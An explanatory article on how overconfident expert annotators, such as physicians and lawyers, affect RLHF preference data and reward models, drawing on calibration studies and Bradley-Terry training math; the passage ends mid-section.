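# Overconfident expert annotators and preference data for reward models

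## What does it mean for an expert annotator to be overconfident?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. For questions in medicine, law or science, developers increasingly pay physicians, lawyers and scientists to judge the answers. These expert annotators are overconfident when the certainty they state or act on exceeds how often judgments of that kind turn out to be right.

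Suppose a patient taking dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot whether it is safe to start atorvastatin for high cholesterol. The chatbot produces two answers. Answer A warns against the combination, and answer B reassures the patient that nothing needs to change. A physician compares them, picks B and marks it "much better". But the databases that clinicians use to check for drug interactions disagree about this pair. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) compared three of them. Micromedex rated the pair a major interaction to avoid, while Lexicomp and Drugs.com both rated it a minor one needing no action.

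### From one label to a trained model

The developer stores the comparison as a preference pair: the patient's question, the two answers, and a label for the preferred answer. Annotators often give a preference strength as well. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset from NVIDIA (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators chose from six grades, ranging from "much better" for one answer through "slightly better" to "much better" for the other.

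Most of that detail is then lost. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes early work that collected ratings on an eight-point scale but reduced them to a binary signal before training. Almost everyone does the same, according to Lambert's accompanying lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. Unless the developer turns the strength of the preference into a soft label (a probability) or a margin (a minimum gap between scores), the physician's "much better" counts as much as a "slightly better" would have. The comparison is also only relative, so if both answers about dabigatran were wrong, one would still enter the data as the chosen answer.

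The next step is the reward model, usually a language model whose output layer the developer has replaced with one that produces a single number, the reward. Training fits these numbers to the labels under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption about how rewards relate to choices:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = reward of B − reward of A

The difference d is the log-odds of the preference. If annotators would choose B nine times in ten, the odds are 9 to 1, and B's reward must be higher than A's by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves d unchanged, so comparisons can determine only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximizing the average logarithm of P over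 all the winners.

A physician who says B is "much better" than A may mean that B is better by a lot, or that they are very sure B is better. A physician can also be certain that B is better by only a little, as when A is the same text with a typing error. Bradley-Terry can't represent that combination, because the gap that measures the size of B's advantage also determines B's chance of winning. A gap of 2.2, for example, always means a 90% chance.

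The developer then uses the reward model to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. The chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits how much the chatbot can exploit errors in the scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. The reward of an answer becomes a constant times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer is under the new chatbot than under the starting model, plus a term that cancels because it is the same for both answers. Liu and colleagues derive this from the same penalized objective and the same Bradley-Terry formula, so DPO makes the same assumption about what a label means.

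### Confidence against accuracy

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy, and it is a property of many judgments. If the physician is 90% sure about dabigatran and turns out wrong, that proves nothing, because one in ten such judgments should be wrong. Suppose instead that the physician judges 400 pairs and states a probability each time. With invented numbers, the record might look like this:

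| Stated confidence | Judgments | Correct | Share correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 |
| 70% | 50 | 33 | 66% | 4 |
| 80% | 100 | 72 | 72% | 8 |
| 90% | 100 | 78 | 78% | 12 |
| 99% | 100 | 85 | 85% | 14 |

Average confidence is 83.5% and accuracy is 74.5%, so this physician is overconfident by 9 percentage points on average. The physician is not overconfident at 60% confidence and is most overconfident at 99%. The gap at 99% is even larger relative to the others on the log-odds scale, where 99% confidence is 4.6 and the matching 85% accuracy is only 1.7, while 80% confidence is 1.4 and the matching 72% accuracy is 0.9. Overconfidence on hard items and underconfidence on easy ones can cancel out in an average, so it is common to also report the average size of the gaps, ignoring their sign.

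Measuring overconfidence takes a lot of data. With twenty judgments at a given confidence level, the standard error in the share correct is about nine percentage points, enough to hide a real ten-point gap between confidence and accuracy. Good calibration also doesn't imply knowledge. An annotator who says 60% about everything and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but not very useful.

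Overconfidence also differs from unreliability. Some researchers multiply the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a reliability parameter for each annotator, which Liu and colleagues describe as a measure of how closely a person's choices follow the underlying rewards. With a reward difference of 1, an annotator with a reliability of 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time. If that annotator feels 88% sure, which would be right for a reliability of 2, they are overconfident by 15 percentage points.

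*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) showed that psychologists have used "overconfidence" for three different things. Overestimation is too high an opinion of one's own performance, as when a student thinks she got five questions out of ten right but got three. Overplacement is an exaggerated belief that one is better than others, as when she thinks her score was the best in the class but half the class did better. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's belief is true. When asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, people tend to give ranges so narrow that fewer than half contain the right answer.

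These kinds of overconfidence do not rise and fall together. On hard tasks, people overestimate how well they did but wrongly believe that others did better. On easy tasks, they underestimate how well they did but wrongly believe that they did better than others. So a study showing that doctors think they are better than their colleagues would provide little evidence about whether their labels are too certain.

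The confidence that matters for a label is the annotator's confidence about that single item. Moore and Healy discuss a classic quiz question, whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and observe that on two-option items like this overestimation and overprecision are "one and the same". Being too sure of the answer means overrating one's chance of having got it right. A preference pair is also a two-option item. Overplacement isn't part of the label itself, but it could plausibly affect how the annotator chooses the label, for instance if a physician who feels superior to colleagues doesn't bother to look up the interaction.

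An expert annotator might be too cautious rather than overconfident. Moore and Healy list easy items and high skill among the conditions under which people are most likely to underestimate their own performance. Whether doctors, lawyers and forecasters overestimate or underestimate themselves has to be measured.

### Right about what?

When the question is which answer is better, it isn't obvious how to fill in the table's column for correct judgments. There are three possible ways to do it.

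The cleanest standard for checking an expert's confidence is a fact or a later outcome. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to estimate the probability of reaching a stated goal in a real case, then compared the estimates with how the cases ended. For a question about taking dabigatran with atorvastatin, the outcome would be the rate of bleeding or clotting in patients who take both. But outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, and two answers that differ only in tone or completeness may have no outcome to check.

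Another standard is the share of qualified experts who would agree. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) applies this idea to preference data in general, treating the preference probability as the preference in a whole population and one annotator's label as a random draw from it. By this standard, an annotator who is 90% sure of B expects nine in ten colleagues to choose B. A reward model fitted to labels from many experts also roughly estimates this share, whatever the developer intended it to estimate.

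But the number depends on who is asked. *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology*, a guide to surveying clinicians about treatment decisions, warns that specialists frequently prefer the treatment they usually perform, and that even colleagues with the same background at the same center may recommend different treatments for the same patient. The guide explicitly does not try to identify "the right treatment" by polling opinions.

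The remaining candidate is the expert's own judgment on a second look, a weaker test of whether the same person would choose B again after forgetting the first choice. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, reanalyzed data on 102 radiologists who read some of the same mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The median radiologist changed 21% of the diagnoses. Among 13 readers of spine X-rays, the figure was 13%. If a person picks one option with probability q on every look, two looks differ with probability 2q(1 − q), so a change rate of 21% corresponds to q of about 88%. This calculation treats all cases as alike, but some are near coin flips and others hardly ever change.

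There is less evidence on preference labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test in which ten lay users compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 34 of 46 (74%) for pairs they had first marked "much better" and 17 of 29 (59%) for "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few pairs it could well be chance, and lay users' taste in chatbot answers is different from an expert judgment such as a physician's view of a drug interaction. Still, 74% is a good deal less consistent than "much better" suggests.

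The mammogram and spine data allow a comparison of all three standards because follow-up had established the correct diagnoses. Litvinova and colleagues began with a simple model in which an expert samples several cues from a case and goes with the majority of them. If most cues favor one diagnosis, most experts will choose it, feel confident, and choose it again months later, even if it is wrong. As the model predicts, experts were more confident and more consistent on cases where their colleagues agreed with them, even though they did not know what their colleagues had said. For the mammograms, this held whether or not the majority was right; the spine set had few cases that most readers got wrong. Confidence predicted accuracy only to the extent that the majority was usually correct.

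The same label can be overconfident by one standard but not by another. Suppose the physician is 95% sure that B is better and always checks interactions in Lexicomp. On a second look, the physician will check Lexicomp again and pick B again, so 95% is fair as a prediction of that repeat choice. If a hundred physicians were asked, some of whom use Micromedex, perhaps 65 would choose B, and the same label would be overconfident by 30 points as a prediction of colleagues' choices. It might or might not be overconfident when measured against what happens to patients, and we can't tell which from the databases. Shareef and colleagues found that all three databases gave the same severity to only 39 of the 107 drug pairs they had in common, but did not check any of the ratings against actual harm. Anyone who calls an annotator overconfident therefore has to name the standard. For a drug interaction,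 it should be the patient outcome wherever someone has measured it. For the tone of an answer, agreement among suitable judges may be the only standard available.

### Who does the labelling

Developers turn to experts because lay annotators cannot judge the harder questions. Wang and colleagues argue that difficult tasks need specialists, and they see evidence of specialists' value in the fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring them despite having the strongest language models. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company's network had more than 260 physicians, who had reviewed over 700,000 example responses, checking, among other things, whether they sounded too confident. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Meta compiled a clinical training dataset for its Muse Spark model with the help of over 1,000 physicians.

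OpenAI has made little public about how such judgments reach the model. According to its June post, they become rubrics and evaluation criteria, while in January OpenAI (2026) wrote that the physicians' feedback had "directly informed model training". Neither post mentions preference pairs or reward models, so placing these physicians in the pipeline described above would be a guess.

Public datasets disclose more, though unevenly. As of 2026, Lambert writes, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it; NVIDIA's HelpSteer series is the largest recent release of such data. Smaller expert datasets often describe their annotators. *JudgmentBench* (2026) includes summary information on 51 lawyers who compared legal work, including their practice areas, and *Med-RewardBench* (2025) relied on three general practitioners with four to five years of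 clinical experience. Credentials like these are evidence of training but not of calibration, which takes a record like the table above to establish.

HelpSteer3-Preference used over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Science items required a relevant degree, and coding items required work experience in software. General items had no such requirement, yet their ratings show much the same pattern as the specialists' ratings, with peaks near "better" in each direction. Ratings on multilingual items cluster around a tie instead. One vendor supplied the annotators for general, science and coding items, and another supplied those for multilingual items. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first vendor trained its annotators, openly or not, to give stronger judgments, though easier multilingual prompts could also explain the difference. An expert's rating of "much better" may therefore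 partly reflect the vendor's conventions.

Three to five annotators rated each item, and Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings closest to one another, dropping the item if even those were more than two steps apart. This filtering gives cleaner training data and very high inter-rater agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect). But it also discards many of the ratings that would show how many other specialists disagreed with a confident label.

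## How well does the confidence of doctors, lawyers and forecasters match their accuracy?

When professionals are very sure of something, they are usually right less often than they think. The gap is about six percentage points for dermatologists choosing among possible diagnoses, and more than thirty for security officials who call a statement about world affairs 90% likely. A few groups are too cautious. All of this evidence concerns how well experts' confidence matches the truth when they diagnose patients, predict court cases or forecast events. Nobody trained a reward model on their answers.

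### Doctors

In an online experiment, 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. Each case was revealed in stages, from the patient's history to the definitive test results, and after each stage the internists listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They diagnosed 55% of the easier cases correctly but only 6% of the harder ones, while their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. A rating of 6.4 isn't necessarily a claim to be right 64% of the time, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but this probably doesn't explain why confidence fell so much less than accuracy. The internists did notice the difficulty, since they asked for reference materials more often on the harder cases. However, the more confident they were, the fewer additional tests they requested.

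*Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* found a similar pattern. Across seven cases, participants' accuracy ranged from 70% on the easiest to 35% on the hardest, while their average confidence on those two cases was 7.2 and 6.3 out of 10.

An experiment led by Charles Friedman is often cited alongside these results, but it found underconfidence as well as overconfidence. According to *You think the diagnosis is correct* (Today's Hospitalist, 2005), Friedman's team gave long summaries of difficult cases to senior medical students, third-year residents and faculty internists. The summaries often left out the biopsy or scan that would have settled the diagnosis. Residents diagnosed 44% of cases correctly and faculty 50%. To measure confidence, the researchers asked participants how likely they would be to seek further help. Faculty members' confidence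 did not match their correctness in 36% of cases, and in nearly two thirds of those the doctor doubted a correct diagnosis.

So the faculty were underconfident more often than overconfident. Based on the same percentages, 50 out of 100 faculty diagnoses were right, and the doctors doubted about 23 of those and were confident in the other 27. But they were also confident in 13 wrong diagnoses. If a developer had kept only the 40 diagnoses these doctors felt sure of, about a third would still have been wrong.

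The medical task closest to annotation comes from dermatology. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026) asked 24 board-certified dermatologists, 31 residents and 14 medical students to diagnose skin conditions from 50 photographs of biopsy-confirmed cases. For each photograph, participants picked one of three diagnoses and stated their confidence, from 33% (a pure guess) to 100%. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 6.3 points among the dermatologists, 5.5 among the residents and 14.8 among the students. The trained doctors were thus much better calibrated than the students, but the dermatologists were no better calibrated than the residents. The groups were small, and participants did not see the patient history that a real consultation would provide.

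Besides calibration, psychologists measure resolution, which is whether people are surer when they are right than when they are wrong. Helm and colleagues measured it with a rank correlation between each person's confidence and correctness, which averaged 0.35 for dermatologists, 0.23 for residents and 0.07 for students. If we compare one right and one wrong diagnosis by the same person, ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.35 means that the right one got the higher confidence about 68% of the time. The figure is about 62% for residents and 54% for students, where 50% would mean that confidence carried no information. The internal medicine residents in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* were also surer of their correct diagnoses, by about 0.9 standard deviations. Doctors' confidence is therefore worth recording even when it is too high.

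Doctors appear to do better in ordinary practice than in these experiments. *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* followed residents through 55 real cases. In most cases, the resident had suspected the final diagnosis from the start, and the residents rated 67% of those diagnoses "practically certain". Their final diagnoses matched the senior physician's in 93% of cases. This is a weaker standard than the experiments used, because a senior physician can be wrong too, but the results show no sign of the collapse seen on the hard written cases.

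### A tilt toward disease

Doctors' probabilities can also be wrong in a way that isn't quite overconfidence. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 primary care practitioners, mostly physicians. The practitioners read four short scenarios and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The researchers compared the median estimates with ranges they had derived from published evidence:

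| Disease | Before test: estimate | Evidence | After positive: estimate | Evidence | After negative: estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% | 50% | 10–19% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% | 5% | under 0.05% |
| Cardiac ischemia | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% | 5% | 0.4–2.5% |
| Urinary infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% | 5% | 0–0.1% |

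Every estimate of the chance of disease is too high, but that does not always make the practitioner overconfident. Someone who gives a 50% chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram is underconfident, because the evidence justifies being more than 90% sure that the patient does not have cancer. In the pneumonia and urinary infection scenarios, overestimating the chance of disease does produce overconfidence. The median practitioner was 80% sure of a urinary infection in a patient who had foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating, and who almost certainly had no infection. In that scenario, 71% of practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics.

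Most of the error was in practitioners' estimates of the probability of disease before the test. A test result multiplies the odds of disease by a factor called the likelihood ratio. For a positive urine culture, the evidence supports a ratio of nine, and the median practitioner's estimates implied the same. But the median estimate before the test was 20%, when it should have been at most 1%. Multiplying the odds by nine raises a 1% probability to only about 8%. For the stress test, practitioners also overrated the result itself. Their estimates implied a ratio of about 21, when the evidence supports one between two and three.

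Morgan and colleagues also posed a purely numerical problem. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test catches every case but gives a false positive in 5% of healthy people. Participants had to estimate the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. The answer is about 2%, because out of 1,000 people, one sick person and about 50 healthy ones will test positive. The median answer was 95%. Some of the participants' errors may therefore come from difficulty working with probabilities, which matters for any scheme that asks annotators to state them.

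In *The Perceived Ability of Gastroenterologists, Hepatologists and Surgeons*, Cucchetti, Evans and colleagues (2020) tested 278 specialists, about 21% of those invited. The paper offers only weak evidence for its warning about overconfidence leading to medical errors. The test consisted of 50 general-knowledge statements unrelated to medicine, such as whether the Euphrates runs through Baghdad. The specialists' estimates of how likely the statements were to be true were also too high below about 60% and too low above it. Except in a narrow band just above 50%, this means their estimates were too close to 50%, which is underconfidence.

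### Lawyers

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 481 lawyers to predict the outcomes of cases they expected to go to trial within a year. On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of reaching their minimum goal, and 57% did. That seven-point gap is modest, but the errors were larger at both ends of the scale. Estimates between 46% and 65% were about right. Above 65%, lawyers were overconfident, and the gap widened as their estimates rose. The most confident civil lawyers estimated 81% on average, and 63% of them reached their goal.

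Lawyers who put their chance of success at 45% or less gave an average estimate of 27%, but 48% of them succeeded. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues call this underconfidence, which correctly describes how the lawyers rated their chances. These lawyers were also too sure of failure, much as other lawyers were too sure of success, because their estimates implied a 73% chance of falling short and only 52% did. This second reading is the relevant one for a preference pair, because 27% for answer A is the same judgment as 73% for answer B.

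Some of this pattern would appear even among unbiased lawyers. Suppose every case had a 57% chance of success and the lawyers' estimates scattered randomly around 57%. Those who happened to say 85% would look overconfident, and those who said 27% would look too pessimistic. Random error and wishful thinking have different remedies, but in both cases the most confident judgments need discounting.

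More experienced lawyers were just as overconfident. Those with more than ten years of practice estimated a 63% chance of success on average and succeeded 55% of the time, while those with ten years or less estimated 65% and succeeded 57% of the time. Senior lawyers may take on harder cases, which could hide some improvement.

Making lawyers think about failure didn't help either. The researchers asked 212 of them to list reasons why they might miss their goal before estimating their chances of meeting it, a technique that had worked for general-knowledge questions. Their average estimate was 64.3%, the same as that of the 269 lawyers who listed no reasons. Eighteen of the 212 wouldn't name any reasons. The technique didn't help the overconfident lawyers, for whom it was intended. Among lawyers with low estimates, those who had listed reasons were better calibrated, but there were only 27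 of them.

The study's analysis excludes 331 of the 859 lawyers who gave an estimate, because their trials were postponed until after the study ended. If those cases had more problems than the rest, the lawyers' true overconfidence was larger than the study measured.

A lawyer predicting their own case also has a side to defend. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) isolated the effect of taking a side by randomly assigning 391 law students to roles in a classroom exercise, a mock Supreme Court argument of a real insider-trading case. Afterward, 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of those who had played justices and 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. Because roles were assigned at random, the 30-point difference between the two sides must come from the role. Most students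 had known their role for 40 minutes or less. Reminding some of them to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference.

### Forecasters

The largest gap between confidence and accuracy is among people whose careers depend on judging uncertain situations. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, making over 63,000 judgments in total. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

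This overconfidence was large enough to cancel out what the officials knew. Their score on each statement was the squared difference between the probability they gave and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so a lower score is better. Answering 50% to every statement scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. Yet the statements they rated likelier were true more often, so they did have knowledge. If they had been less certain of every judgment, 96% of them would have improved their scores.

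Using words instead of numbers made little difference. Some officials chose from a list of phrases that US intelligence agencies use, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. This result is relevant to annotators, who also grade their preferences in words.

The officials also tended to overestimate the chances that the statements they were shown were true. Half of them might estimate the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two groups' average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. Morgan and colleagues' practitioners, who also considered one named possibility at a time, similarly overestimated the chances of disease.

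Other forecasters were better calibrated. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, gave a 95% chance to events that happened about 85% of the time. The same article cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were systematically underconfident. Some scholars believe that the culture of their profession discourages risky claims. The analysts were also doing their real jobs, while the NATO officials were answering a survey quickly, so the officials' 33-point gap measures intuition, and careful work may reduce it.

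In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with excellent track records) answered questions about AI, climate technology, weapons and other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their answers to the 38 questions with known outcomes. On four measures of AI progress, the domain experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

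One such surprise would not show that the forecasters were overconfident. Four in the same direction are stronger evidence, but all four resulted from the rapid improvement of language models, so they amount to fewer than four independent tests. The forecasters were not pessimistic about all technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the domain experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both beat educated members of the public, but neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

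More recent reviews of AI forecasts also find errors in both directions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the measurable predictions of their own scenario of rapid AI progress and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised in July to about 75%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, some forecasters expected scores near 90% by the end of 2025, but the best score was around 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. These are mostly errors about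 speed, and they show overconfidence only if the forecasters left too little room for being wrong, which nobody can check unless the forecasts included probabilities or ranges.

### Difficulty and feedback

The clearest finding from the studies of internists and dentists is that difficulty affects confidence less than it affects accuracy. This fits Moore and Healy's findings on hard and easy tasks. A possible reason is that experts follow the majority of the cues, as in Litvinova and colleagues' model, so a misleading case can feel just as clear as a straightforward one.

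This also means that the choice of questions affects the result. A researcher who selects tricky items can make people look overconfident even if they are well calibrated on the items they normally meet. Friedman's team removed decisive test results, and Helm and colleagues added two plausible wrong diagnoses to every photograph. The NATO officials and Cucchetti and colleagues' specialists did nearly the same task, putting probabilities on true-or-false statements, but one group was overconfident and the other underconfident. Harder statements could explain that as well as any difference between the professions. The numbers from these studies are therefore not fixed properties of doctors, lawyers or officials.

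Weather forecasters are the classic example of good calibration. When they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. They make similar forecasts every day, state them as numbers and soon find out whether it rained. Most lawyers and doctors get slower and less clear feedback. Lawyers also misremember it. When Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues interviewed lawyers after their cases had ended, 66% said they had reached their goal, but only 57% had reached the goal they originally stated. Going by their own reports, the lawyers had slightly underestimated their chances, so they had no reason to become more cautious. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* recounts a similar finding by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for a long study of political experts' predictions. The experts took full credit for judgments that looked wise in hindsight and explained away the failures.

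Medical feedback can mislead even a doctor with a perfect memory. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics to a patient who never had a urinary infection, the patient will probably have no infection afterward, and the prescription will appear to have worked. If the doctor had sent the patient home untreated, the result would have shown that there was never an infection.

An older Dutch study discussed by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues gives the best hint within a single profession that feedback matters. Among criminal lawyers, years of practice didn't predict good calibration, but specialization did, measured by how many cases of a given type a lawyer handled per year. Frequent similar cases give a lawyer more chances to compare predictions with results. Still, specialists may differ from other lawyers in other ways, and weather forecasters differ from lawyers in more than feedback. Goodman-Delahunty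 and colleagues point out that meteorologists can't affect the weather and care less about the outcome, while lawyers can affect their cases and badly want to win them. Experiments that give people feedback or training can separate these causes in a way that comparisons between professions can't, and even a two-minute briefing on past overconfidence improved the NATO officials' scores.

### From diagnosing a patient to comparing two answers

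None of the doctors, lawyers or forecasters above compared two finished answers, as an expert annotator does. The closest match is the photograph task of Helm and colleagues, in which participants chose among options that somebody else had written and then rated their confidence in that choice. The results suggest a gap of several points between trained specialists' confidence and their accuracy on items without decisive information. The gap could be larger or smaller for annotators comparing two paragraphs about dabigatran and atorvastatin.

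The lawyers' results probably apply least well to annotation. Two likely sources of their optimism were having a client and being able to influence the outcome, and an annotator has neither. A lawyer comparing two summaries of a contract might be much better calibrated than the same lawyer predicting a trial. But the most confident lawyers were also the most overconfident, and the same pattern appeared among the NATO officials, who had no client either. It is reasonable to expect this pattern in annotation too, at least on items where the expert has to rely on judgment rather than look up the answer.

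The effect of difficulty on overconfidence probably carries over to preference annotation as well, but within limits. Specialists get the harder questions, and when both answers come from a strong model, even specialists may find it hard to tell which is better. If their confidence is as insensitive to difficulty as the internists' was, their overconfidence will be greatest on these items. However, an internist who has to come up with a diagnosis can be wrong 94% of the time, while an annotator who guesses between two answers will be right half the time. An annotator who is 80% sure while guessing is overconfident by 30 points. At the same confidence, the gap can be wider only on pairs where the worse answer looks better to the expert and accuracy falls below half.

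Seeing the options might raise confidence. In Friedman's study, medical students' confidence matched their correctness in 78% of cases, more often than residents' or faculty members' did, because the cases were so hard for the students that they knew they didn't know the answer. In the dermatology experiment, where students only had to recognize the right diagnosis from a list of three, they were the most overconfident group. The two experiments differed in many ways, including how the researchers measured confidence, but reading a fluent, complete answer plausibly makes annotators feel more knowledgeable than they would if they had to write one.

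Experts probably get worse feedback when they annotate than when they practice. A physician who treats patients sometimes sees them again, but one who labels answers ordinarily doesn't learn what happened to the patient, who may be hypothetical. A developer can mix in questions with known answers and tell annotators how they did. If annotators learn only whether their labels matched the vendor's guidelines or other annotators' choices, they may get better at predicting those without getting better at predicting what is true.

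The biases that Morgan and colleagues and the NATO survey found could also affect labels, though probably not equally. Showing annotators two answers side by side may weaken the tendency to believe whichever statement is presented, because they see both possibilities, but it wouldn't correct a wrong starting probability. A physician who believes that 20% of patients with foul-smelling urine and no other symptoms have an infection, when at most 1% do, may well prefer the answer that recommends antibiotics. Many colleagues would probably choose the same answer, because the median estimates of residents, attending physicians and nurse practitioners were all far too high.

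## How can an expert's overconfidence get into a reward model?

An expert's overconfidence often can't get into a reward model. When a developer keeps only the winner of each comparison, a physician who is 55% sure that answer B is better gives the same hard label as one who is 95% sure. Overconfidence matters only if it changes which answer wins or how much the label counts in training. The evidence on how this could happen is mostly about the step from labels to reward model. It consists of mathematical analysis and training experiments that did not measure the annotators' calibration.

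Suppose B really is the better answer about dabigatran and atorvastatin, and 75% of a large group of physicians, judging independently, pick it. As before, d is the reward of B minus the reward of A. Write σ(d) for the Bradley-Terry probability that B wins. Training minimizes the average loss:

loss(d) = −0.75 ln σ(d) − 0.25 ln σ(−d)

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − 0.75, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.75, at a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. The calculation does not include how sure the physicians felt.

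An experiment in *Judging with Confidence* (2025) suggests that models can learn such probabilities from hard labels in practice. It trained AI judges to predict what share of a population would prefer each of two answers. Judges trained on 50,000 prompts with one binary label each did better than judges trained on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, although the two groups also used different training methods.

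The 75% result depends on having many labels for the same pair or for similar pairs. With a single hard label, the loss −ln σ(d) keeps falling as d grows, so a reward model that memorizes its training pairs gives the labeled preferences probabilities ever closer to 100%. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of open chatbots, describes making only one pass through the preference data because longer training led to overfitting. This kind of overconfidence comes from the training and would arise even if every annotator were perfectly calibrated.

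### Ties, skips and lookups

Confidence can change which response an annotator prefers if it stops them from checking facts. Wang, Zeng and colleagues encouraged the annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference to search the internet for facts. A physician who feels sure about a drug interaction may skip the search, much as the more confident internists requested fewer additional tests. Any resulting mistake enters the data as an ordinary hard label, and adding more physicians won't reduce the error if they all skip the search for the same reason.

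Overconfident annotators may also pick a response when they should choose "tie", "unsure" or "skip". Suppose that 40% of the physicians who label a pair are only guessing, and the other 60% are right nine times in ten. If the guessers skipped the pair, the reward model would learn 90%, a gap of 2.20. If they guess at random instead, the share choosing B falls to 74% and the gap to 1.05. *How Humans Help LLMs* uses the same formula for careless annotators, whom it models as flipping a coin. So physicians who guess without realizing it can make the reward model less certain than it should be.

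The result is worse if the guesses lean in one direction. Physicians who can't tell which answer is medically better might all pick the longer one or the one that sounds more confident. The reward model would then learn to reward length or a confident tone, and more labels of this kind would reinforce the error.

Sometimes the developer doesn't let annotators rate two answers as "equally good." Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) left this option out of *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look harder for differences. Annotators could still skip a task or mark both answers as invalid. Most of the remaining information about doubt was in the disagreements between annotators, and the researchers excluded the 22% of pairs whose average rating rounded to zero. This keeps doubtful pairs from misleading the reward model,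 but the model is also never trained on two answers that deserve nearly equal scores.

Such examples appear to help. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) found that including a certain proportion of ties improved reward models trained on the same total number of pairs. Doubt also becomes more common as chatbots improve. In the Llama 2 data, the share of pairs that annotators marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose dramatically as newer versions of the model supplied the answers. An expert who never uses these options will therefore do more harm when comparing answers from a strong model.

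### Strength ratings turned into probabilities

Confidence has a more direct route if the developer uses preference strength. One way is to convert each rating into a soft label z, the probability that B is better. Liu, Pan and colleagues train on the cross-entropy loss:

loss(d) = −z ln σ(d) − (1 − z) ln σ(−d)

The loss has slope σ(d) − z, where d is the difference between the two rewards and z is the label, so it is lowest at d = ln(z / (1 − z)), the log-odds of the label. A hard label sets z to 0 or 1, and a tie sets it to 0.5, which pulls the two rewards together.

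Suppose a physician is 95% sure of each choice on some kind of question but is right only 75% of the time. A calibrated physician would write 0.75, which gives a reward gap of 1.10 between the chosen answer and the other. The overconfident physician writes 0.95, which gives a gap of ln 19, or 2.94, so a single label makes the gap 2.7 times too large.

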